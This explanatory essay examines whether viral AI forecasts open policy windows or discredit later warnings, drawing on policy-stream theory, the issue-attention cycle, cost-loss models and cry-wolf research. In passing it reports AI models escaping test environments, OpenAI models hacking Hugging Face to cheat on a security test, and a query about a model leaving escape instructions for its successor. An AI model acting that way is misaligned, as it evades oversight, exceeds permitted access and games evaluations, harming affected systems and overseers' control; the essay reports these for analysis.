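# Viral AI forecasts: whether they open policy windows or discredit later warnings

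## What viral AI forecasts, policy windows and credibility are

A viral AI forecast is a prediction about artificial intelligence that reaches a mass audience within days, well beyond its author's usual readers. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have made several since 2023, mostly about AI systems that overtake human abilities or escape human control. Some people who work on AI policy think these forecasts make new laws more likely, because politicians face pressure to address a problem they would otherwise put off. Others think that each dramatic prediction that fails to come true makes people less willing to believe the next warning, even if it is correct. Both effects could occur at once.

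A case from September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell what effect a viral forecast has. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned in a series of posts on the social platform X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill and might introduce it the following week. Work on the bill had begun before the posts, although the timing makes it look as if they prompted it. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", as Rozen (2026) reported. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026),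 in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

A forecast, in the strict sense, gives a probability, a date or both. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In a reply to Coxon, he forecast a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the reply.

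A scenario describes one possible future in detail, as a sequence of events. Its author doesn't have to think that exact sequence is likely. Each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen as written. For example, if a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10).

A warning is a call to act on a danger, and it doesn't need a number or a date. Coxon's posts were mostly a warning that two companies were racing each other and "gambling with our lives". He also relayed a forecast, writing that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

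Editors and other users of X then cut such statements down to a line, which removes the probability from a forecast. Someone who sees only that Hubinger thinks "AI could kill all humans" can't tell whether he meant 10% or 90%. A scenario shortened this way keeps its date, but readers no longer learn that it is one of many possible paths. *AI 2027* is a story of the near future by a group of forecasters, and a reader who sees only the title will probably take the year for the prediction.

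When a warning spreads, its reasoning tends to get lost. The news site Common Dreams reported that industry insiders had warned that AI "could wipe out humanity within years". This kept the "could" but turned a claim about what AI developers believe into a claim about AI, though the article later quoted Coxon's own wording. His argument was narrower than either version. As Stanciuc points out, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake, and said that private companies should not make decisions of this size alone. A legislator could act on that part of the warning, but it is also the part least likely to fit in a headline.

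Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, said reporters treated pollution and the greenhouse effect the same way. In her account, they goad people into dramatic statements, exaggerate these into "screaming headlines", and look for doubters once everyone is scared. This is her impression as a columnist, with no count to support it. If she is right, the same newsrooms produce both the exaggeration and the later disbelief, and both may hurt a careful author.

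Four viral moments have drawn most of the argument about AI:

- March 2023, the pause letter: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023, the extinction statement: researchers and heads of AI companies signed a single sentence that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
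- April 2025, *AI 2027*: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published their scenario.
- 8 September 2026, the Coxon thread: the resignation posts on X.

Only *AI 2027* and the Coxon thread give dates for the danger. The pause letter and the extinction statement don't say by what year anything should happen, so nobody can show that they got the timing wrong, although an audience may still come to feel that they did.

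### Policy windows, focusing events and the attention cycle

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes his model of policymaking as three streams that run largely independently of each other. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds ideas and draft solutions, which people inside and outside government work on all the time, whether or not anyone is paying attention. The political stream holds conditions such as the national mood and election results. A policy window is a short period when all three line up, so that a law or rule can pass.

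In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs have to bring the streams together. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, quotes his definition of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They spend time, money and energy persuading others that their preferred solution fits the problem now in the news. The solution usually has to exist already, because attention moves on quickly and someone who starts drafting when the problem reaches the front page will probably finish too late.

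The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* uses American mortgage lending as an example. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a federal agency to police mortgages and credit cards. The idea had little support until home foreclosures spread across the country (problems) and the 2008 election brought in a president and larger congressional majorities that favoured new rules (politics). In 2010 Congress created the agency as part of the Dodd-Frank banking law.

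A viral forecast acts on the problem stream and perhaps on the national mood, but it does not supply a bill or change the legislative calendar. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now" (quoted by Gold the next day). A week later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the November midterm elections "essentially shut". The House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would run past Election Day.

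Kingdon built his scheme to explain how an issue gets onto the agenda, and later scholars extended it to cover the decision itself. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates the two, counting an idea as adopted only when government selects it over its rivals and formally makes it policy. A forecast could therefore open a window in Kingdon's original sense, leading to hearings and draft bills, without leading to a law. DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 articles whose reviewers complained that scholars used Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions. The reasoning also becomes circular if an analyst calls a window open only after a law has passed, because every open window will then have produced a law. A fair test needs signs visible before the outcome, such as a draft text, a scheduled vote or a committee hearing.

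Problems often gain attention through a focusing event. Kingdon used the term broadly, to include crises and disasters but also symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, who has studied disasters and the laws that follow them, narrowed it to an event that is sudden, relatively rare, harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come), and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's version was too broad. The grounding of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989 fits the narrower definition well. Congress had been deadlocked over liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

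Whether a viral post counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. Under Kingdon's, it could count as a symbol that catches on. Under Birkland's, it is a doubtful case at best, because a post about harm injures nobody. September 2026 is a messy test because Coxon's viral thread followed real incidents. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. A week after the thread, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, and the letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) gave recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" as a reason. There is no obvious way to separate the thread's influence on the senators from that of the incidents.

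Attention also fades, and Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how. His issue-attention cycle of 1972 has five stages, which Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list:

1. The pre-problem state: the problem exists, but mostly specialists notice it.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: the public takes fright and expects a quick solution.
3. Counting the cost: people learn how much money and sacrifice a real solution would take.
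4. Fading interest: people get discouraged or bored, and other issues crowd in.
5. The post-problem state: the issue has left the centre of attention, though any agencies or programmes it produced may remain.

Downs had the environment in mind. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* traces the decline using Harris polls that asked Americans for the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to tackle. Mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970, apparently because other issues rose and people tend to name whatever is prominent in the news. This kind of question measures salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others. Someone can worry about dirty rivers as much as before and still answer "inflation". Polls on AI have the same ambiguity.

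Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle on the US government. They coded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when it created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade; for the environment, two thirds of the changes came in the 1970s. Activity then declined but stayed above its earlier level. In five areas with peaks in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. The busiest periods came during the peak of public concern or just after it.

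So a burst of attention can have effects that outlast the public's interest, provided that government acts in time. These data cannot show how often it does, because a list of agencies leaves out surges of public alarm that produced no new agency. The data are also grouped by decade, while a viral post may hold attention for a couple of weeks.

### Credibility and false alarms

Source credibility is how competent and honest an audience believes a speaker to be. People may believe one without the other, as when they think a weather forecaster is sincere but bad at the job, or a car dealer is an expert but mainly wants to make a sale. A missed forecast mainly hurts a speaker's reputation for competence, while suspicion about motives hurts the reputation for honesty and can do so long before the predicted date.

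AI companies face an unusual suspicion of dishonesty because they sell the thing they call dangerous. Huamani notes that sceptics see such talk as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, and Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt". Leaving the industry probably made his denial more believable, since a person with no product has less to gain from hype. Even so, within a week President Trump had posted that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", a charge of dishonesty that did not depend on a failed forecast.

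A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not then occur in the stated place or time. Meteorologists keep score with the false alarm ratio:

false alarm ratio = warnings not followed by the event ÷ all warnings issued

If a weather office issues 20 tornado warnings in a season and tornadoes follow 6 of them, its false alarm ratio is 14/20, or 70%. The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings or act on them. A high false alarm ratio does not establish that the effect exists, because people may still take shelter despite the earlier false alarms.

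The false alarm ratio works poorly for AI forecasts. Suppose an expert makes ten separate predictions, gives each a 10% chance, and sees one come true. The expert is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but an audience that heard ten warnings will count nine false alarms, a ratio of 90%. Similarly, if humanity is still here in 2036, many people will say that Hubinger's estimate was wrong. But someone who gives extinction a 10% chance also expects survival nine times in ten, so survival would barely help distinguish that estimate from an estimate of zero. Nobody would be left to record a correct extinction warning, so whatever the true risk, people will only ever see false alarms.

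It is also unclear which warnings should be judged together. A single weather office issues the tornado warnings for its area, so people can judge it by its own record. AI warnings come from hundreds of people with different views, and a listener may blame all of them when one author's predicted date turns out to be wrong.

A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that it fails to come true because people acted on it. If a radio presenter predicts a jam on a bridge and drivers take another road, the bridge stays clear, and to someone standing on it the forecast looks exactly like a false alarm. Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened without the broadcast, which nobody can observe for a one-off event. A viral AI forecast could therefore damage its author's credibility by influencing policy. If a prediction of disaster led to a law, and the law worked, the author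 might well look like someone who had cried wolf.

### Three audiences

Credibility is always credibility with somebody, and the public, officials and fellow experts may not move together.

Most of the public sees the short version of a forecast and has little reason to look up the long one. Reach is a poor guide to belief. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, but that figure doesn't measure how many were convinced or remembered his name in October.

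Officials consider voters, donors and party leaders as well as the forecast. Rozen found that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier statements by AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom join the debate. Democrats reacted much more than Republicans, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that Congress should not smother innovation. These responses are weak evidence of what officials privately believe. A senator may doubt the prediction but back a bill because constituents are frightened, or accept it and still prefer to wait until after an election.

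Fellow experts can read the whole statement and often know the speaker's record. Hubinger called Coxon "correct" the day after the resignation. Colleagues like him are better placed than the public to excuse a failed forecast if the speaker honestly gave it a 10% probability, but they are also more likely to notice an overstatement. An author could lose standing with experts while gaining access to senators.

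## The view that dramatic forecasts open policy windows

The case for dramatic AI forecasts rests on five claims:

- Legislators act on issues that are salient and put off the rest.
- Technical reports do not make an issue salient.
- A vivid story with a date in it can.
- Someone must have a proposal ready when the attention comes.
- If AI progress is fast, any warning early enough to help will look premature.

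The people behind the best-known forecasts have defended parts of this case, though moving legislators was not always their main aim.

### What the forecasters wanted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and calls its scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its authors found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and wanted theirs to be concrete enough for others to check later. On the day of publication, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we just want to have a concrete scenario at all".

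The authors also thought the story form would attract readers. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Kokotajlo, introducing the scenario on a web forum, hoped that it would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare".

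Coxon complained that careful language hides what insiders think. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his resignation posts, in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit to fear in private. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he called on other staff to rethink their work. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he described colleagues who saw a decent chance of disaster but had accepted the race as a fact. He thought that AI escaping human control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted. He named Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, as an inspiration and hoped to do similar work, so the group's viral forecast seems to have encouraged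 his own.

### Whether attention moves legislators

Several legislators acted as though public alarm had given them an opening. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's thread, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg (2026) lists these reactions in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and says no earlier warning from AI company staff had produced anything like them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an esoteric debate turning into a "gut-level question" for lawmakers. The moderator of a Capitol Hill panel on 22 September spoke of an "explosion of interest" in AI risks and said policymakers were beginning to respond more than before (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026).

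However, legislators were already acting on AI. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in early August, a month before Coxon resigned (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. That summer's escapes from test environments may have mattered more than Coxon's thread. When asked why his warning drew wide attention when so many similar ones had not, Coxon said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the escapes (Gizmodo, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*).

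A defender of forecasts can reply that incidents need interpreting. In the best known of the escapes, OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A legislator could easily see that as a security lapse for the company to fix, and a forecast gives them a reason to treat it as an early sign of something much larger. This seems partly right, but it means the forecast's influence depends on the incident. Without the hack, the thread might have drawn no more notice than earlier resignations did.

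The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also doubted that AI would become a top public concern. In a post a few weeks after publication, it stood by its prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, even if advanced hacker AIs existed by then. The group expected the scariest capabilities to stay secret, and it noted that the poll barely moves even for problems that worry many people (climate change had just scored 1%). If the team is right about the poll, a forecast would have to influence policy mainly through officials and their advisers, because few voters would put AI first.

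### Whether the drama does the work

Three resignations seem to support the claim that vivid, dated statements get more views. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a post saying that safety "processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which drew 6.1 million views. Coxon wrote of death by the end of the decade, and that statement passed 100 million views within days. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, also used dramatic language, warning that "the world is in peril", but reached only about 1 million views in the first 48 hours. Sharma's phrase had no date, so the date may matter more than the drama, though three cases are too few to settle that.

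Lichtenberg, who collected these figures, offers two other explanations. The first is that by September 2026 the public had turned against AI companies over data centres, which gave Coxon a receptive audience that Leike had lacked. In one survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity rates. The second is an availability cascade, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief becoming more plausible to people simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

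Neither explanation contradicts the view that drama helps a forecast open a policy window. People who hold this view can argue that a receptive public still needs something to share, and that people don't share technical reports. But they have to accept that an author can't make a forecast go viral at will.

At least one case counts against the claim that sober statements have no effect. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a sober letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Kokotajlo told the legal news site Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. The signatories' positions inside the companies probably mattered more than the letter's wording.

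A different worry is that a vivid scenario may raise a legislator's concern by making one particular future seem more probable than the evidence warrants. AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, describes the simulation heuristic in a footnote to *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* as people's tendency to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, says that readers can take the scenario as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to convert them to its authors' beliefs, and recommends both readings.

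The team responded by showing its uncertainty. It published numerical forecasts alongside the story and wrote two endings, partly because a single ending might have made the team look more confident than it was. These safeguards help only people who read past the headline. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals the AIs have in the story, since any precise guess about such goals is unlikely to be right. He also accepted that including very strange events makes the story easier to criticize.

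### Having a proposal ready

Viral AI warnings have often arrived without the ready-made solution that Kingdon's model requires. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, criticized Coxon mainly because his post left people anxious and he had no answer to "What are we supposed to do about it?" He did tell TIME that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of powerful AI systems to build the next ones faster. This is a clear request to a few executives, but it is not yet a proposal that a senator could put to a vote.

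*AI 2027* had the same gap. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, but at that point the authors wrote that they "may also start working on some policy recommendations", and much of the detail was still unsettled. The recommendations came later in a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare as "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

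Attention could be harmful, not just wasted, if no proposal is ready. Legislators who feel they must act may rush through a badly drafted law, or pass a symbolic one and consider the matter closed. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, Congress passes something close to a symbolic law, an AI Transparency Act, in 2027. He told Lawfare that the act matters but "doesn't really change the situation", because the race continues.

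The AI Futures Project replies that writing scenarios is a good way to find out which proposals lack substance before anyone needs them, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The author of a proposal describes a plausible future in which it makes things better, asking at each step what the companies and governments involved would do next. Some proposals turn out to contain little beyond appealing values. The group thinks "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI risks being one of these unless its supporters can describe how it would work. Other proposals miss the main danger. In *AI 2027*, a company that suspects its best system of having the wrong goals keeps using it anyway, because a Chinese rival is two months behind. The group doubts that a law making developers liable for harm would change that decision, though it accepts that such a law might do some good earlier.

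The method also changed their plan. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that each side would need technology to check the other's compliance, and that much of it did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

This answers the charge that scenario writers have nothing to propose. It doesn't help much with haste, since a legislator in a hurry won't read a long scenario, and the group itself recommends giving busy policymakers a short list of main ideas. New York City is a better example of attention arriving when proposals were ready. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on 5 October while the council was weighing a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).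 But a city has far less power than Congress over how companies train their models.

Even a ready bill needs a favourable political mood. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, reported that President Trump largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with both Congress and industry leaders. Defenders' best reply is that a warning may still influence other parts of government, or other governments, a claim that has to be checked against the legislative record.

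### Warning before the danger is visible

The crash programme in *AI 2040* shows why timing matters to this view. Suppose technology for checking an agreement takes three years to build, and a forecaster sees a 20% chance of dangerous AI within three years. Work has to begin now for the technology to be ready in that case. But there is an 80% chance that the danger will not arrive in those three years, and the forecaster will then look like an alarmist. Waiting until everyone can see the danger avoids that risk but leaves no time to build the technology.

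Coxon's warning was early in this sense. He told Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026) on his departure, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would make companies cut corners in future.

The weakness of this argument is that mistaken warnings look premature too, so a forecaster who is wrong can always answer "not yet" instead of admitting a mistake. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

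A specific date makes a forecast easy to mock, but it also counts in the forecast's favour because people can check it. *AI 2027* described its forecast as "sticking our necks out" so that people could judge years later who was right, and it invited sceptics to bet against it. One accepted bet is for $100 on whether AI will reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in 2025 that "obviously we're gonna be wrong in a bunch of ways", but that trying was still valuable. The team has since revised its dates. Such commitments allow forecasters to be proved wrong, so the argument for early warning is more than an excuse that would fit any outcome.

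### The cost-loss argument

How likely must a disaster be before a warning is worthwhile? Meteorologists and economists answer this with the cost-loss model. Let C be the cost of protective action, L the loss that the action would prevent, and p the probability of the disaster without it. Acting costs C for certain, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore better when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

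If a fruit grower can spend $1 a night to protect a $100 crop from frost, then C = 1, L = 100 and the threshold is 1%. Over 100 nights, each with a 2% chance of frost, protection costs $100. Leaving the crop uncovered would cost $200 on average, from two nights of frost (assuming the grower replants after each loss). Protection therefore saves the grower $100 on average, even though about 98 of the 100 warnings are false alarms.

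Some justified warnings in this model are likely to come true, since a danger with a 90% probability is also above the threshold. But when a loss is very large compared with the cost of preventing it, many dangers worth acting on will have low probabilities, and most warnings about those will be false alarms. People who hold this view conclude that a series of failed AI forecasts would not show that the forecasters were wrong to speak up. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction is over ten times the threshold in this example.

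The numbers for AI are much harder to agree on than those for frost. A grower can look up how often a 2% forecast comes true, but there is no record of past extinctions against which to check Hubinger's estimate. People also disagree about C. *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (WPLG, 2026) reports that Trump has said the United States must not fall behind China, and someone who thinks slowing down would lose a vital race will put C far above 1. At C = 30 the threshold is 30%, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" no longer clearly exceeds it.

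The action also has to work. If a law would prevent only a tenth of the expected loss, the probability needed to justify it rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%. If it would prevent none of the loss, no probability is high enough. Hasty or symbolic laws weaken the case for raising the alarm most on this point, because that case assumes the response will do some good.

The simple model also treats false alarms as costing nothing beyond the wasted protection. Suppose that each one does further damage, K, by making people less likely to respond to a later warning. Acting on a warning then costs C plus, with probability 1 − p, the extra K, and the condition becomes

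p > (C + K)/(L + K).

With C = 1, L = 100 and K = 10, the threshold is 11/110, or 10%. If K is as large as L, the threshold rises to just over 50%, and a forecaster should keep quiet about any event that is less likely than not. The case for dramatic forecasts therefore depends on K being small.

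## The view that missed forecasts discredit later warnings

Critics of dramatic forecasts think K, the damage a false alarm does to later warnings, is large. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Marcus still writes that even 10 to 20 years would not be much time to prepare. In October 2026 he argued on television that AI will cost lives and that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

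Marcus (2026) objects to claims like Coxon's. Two days after the resignation posts, he told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* not to worry about extinction by 2030. He valued the thread for showing what people inside the companies believe, but said he had never seen anyone from that camp explain carefully how machines with the motive and intelligence to kill everyone would manage it.

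Some people who accuse AI forecasters of crying wolf mean that the danger is imaginary, and they cite failed predictions to argue for a lower probability of catastrophe. Marcus, by contrast, expects AGI to arrive eventually and thinks false alarms will have used up people's trust by the time a true one comes. Some people who are much more frightened of AI than he is share this worry.

### How one missed date could hurt everyone

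The argument begins with the claim that audiences are likely to remember the year in the title of *AI 2027* and not its authors' doubts. Even people close to the subject can be unaware of which dates others consider likely. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *consider chilling out in 2028*, one commenter said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines for AGI thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Another participant hadn't known that, having mostly heard people worry about AGI in the next few years.

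The first commenter saw a good reason to emphasize early dates, because if AI is coming soon, action has to start now, while later dates leave time. But the commenter still expected many people to think that forecasters had confidently predicted short timelines, and to hold it against them afterwards.

People may also hold a missed forecast against forecasters who never gave an early date. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, puts Hubinger's 10% estimate in the same tradition as Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's prediction of a man on Mars within ten. Hubinger made neither prediction, and his own estimate covers the decade to 2036. Jones was writing for a campaign against AI harms, and he thinks that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. If a writer sympathetic to AI regulation groups these predictions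 together, a hostile or busy one probably will too.

Someone who publishes a bold forecast gets most of the attention, but if the forecast is wrong, everyone who warns about AI is trusted less. A forecaster who counts only the damage to their own reputation will therefore set K too low.

Opponents also have an incentive to repeat a miss. Marcus recounts in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that a White House adviser complained publicly when a co-author of *AI 2027* moved his dates back. Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the predictions of "the doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". That claim is hard to reconcile with the dates of the forecasts. The pause letter and the extinction statement gave no dates. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, said that AI smarter than people might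 be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. But opponents can persuade people that there have been many misses without counting them accurately.

The claim that lost trust returns slowly has less support. Brenda Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, though a high false alarm ratio does make people less likely to act over time. If the same holds for AI, forecasters can limit the damage by explaining what went wrong, but only if they have shown their reasoning rather than just a number. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at 10%.

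Finally, the most important warning may come last. If dangerous AI arrives in 2040, the public will have heard 17 years of warnings since the pause letter, and politicians who took the early ones seriously might feel foolish. Governments would be hardest to persuade when they most needed to act. However, AI will probably be far more powerful in 2040 than it is now, which might make the early warnings look farsighted. But if people have used very capable systems for years without a disaster, they may conclude that the systems are safe.

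### How large K would have to be

With C = 1 and L = 100, as in the frost example, setting K at 20 raises the threshold for a warning from 1% to (1 + 20)/(100 + 20), or 17.5%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is well above 1% but may be below 17.5%, even though the danger is the same.

In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment would prevent people from going about life normally, because of death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. The blogger wennerberg (2026) quotes the estimate in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* and complains that Shlegeris buried it in dry qualifiers. The estimate implies about an 80% chance that critics will be able to call the forecast a miss in November 2027.

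Is 20 a reasonable value for K? It helps to break K into parts. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a later disaster, also with a loss of 100, that people could prevent if they heeded a warning. If today's false alarm makes them 40 percentage points less likely to heed it, the expected damage is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. (This ignores the small cost of the action itself.) Smaller effects on the audience give much lower thresholds:

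| Fall in the chance that people heed the later warning | K | Threshold for warning now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 5 percentage points | 2.5 | 3.4% |
| 20 percentage points | 10 | 10% |
| 40 percentage points | 20 | 17.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Someone who thinks a missed forecast barely affects the audience should accept many more false alarms than someone who thinks it puts off four listeners in ten, even if they agree on how dangerous AI is.

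K also depends on how soon the danger will come. A person who expects a catastrophe within two years will have few later warnings to give, so K is small and it makes sense to speak up now. K is much larger for a person who expects to need the public's trust in 15 years. When a commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the *AI 2027* team had picked an early date to scare people, one of the team replied, "I honestly thought the timeline was that short." Given that belief, publishing was reasonable. If the belief was wrong, some of the harm will fall on other people.

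Meteorologists have studied a similar problem. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar values to the losses in Aesop's fable. Each warning costs $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 each, and a wolf costs $600 by killing three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his shouts could then be false alarms. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

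Roulston and Smith then assumed that people respond less often to a forecaster who warns at lower probabilities. In one version of their model, people act on about 40% of warnings if the forecaster warns when the probability reaches 1%, and on about 79% if the forecaster waits until it reaches 30%. If the loss is 100 times the cost of protection, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half.

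That supports restraint, but it assumes that the audience is fairly tolerant and that confident forecasts of the danger are common. If the audience hates false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. People then respond only to near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come. AI may be closer to this case, since few forecasters can honestly claim to be nearly certain of a catastrophe. Roulston and Smith also note that little is known about how false alarms affect people's response.

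### Earlier predictions of doom

Some critics think past false alarms are enough to discredit warnings about AI. The columnist George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, describes the history of technology as "littered with apocalyptic warnings". People who make this argument often mention trains and electricity, but neither is a good example. Some Victorian doctors speculated, wrongly, that the jolting of railway carriages injured the brain and drove passengers mad. In New York in 1889, after a live wire killed a lineman, John Feeks, above a busy street, angry residents demanded, with some reason, that companies bury their cables. Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current, which a competitor was selling. None of these people thought that humanity would die out, and it is hard to find any expert of the time who did.

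The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, provoked fears about the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the risk and were confident that the collider was safe. There is no such consensus about AI, and some of the field's most respected researchers are among those warning about it.

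The millennium bug is a harder case for both sides. Experts warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years fixing them, little went wrong, and many people now remember it as a panic over nothing. The forecast may have been sound, and failed to come true because people acted on it. If so, a useful warning seems to have left much the same impression as a false one, which counts against the claim that only false warnings damage trust. The bug also had a known fix, which made the warning easier to act on than one about superintelligence.

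Nuclear war is a better comparison, because eminent people predicted it with great confidence. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) collects examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. Soon after the Second World War, the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and inescapable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international politics, said the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that he did not believe anyone could prevent. Mueller thinks Morgenthau lost credibility as the years passed because he had been so certain. He finds AI forecasters more "cagey", because those who gave extinction a 10% chance can say they were 90% right if humanity survives the decade.

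In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026) draws a similar parallel with the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s. Recht adds that charts and simulations can make such forecasts look more objective than they are.

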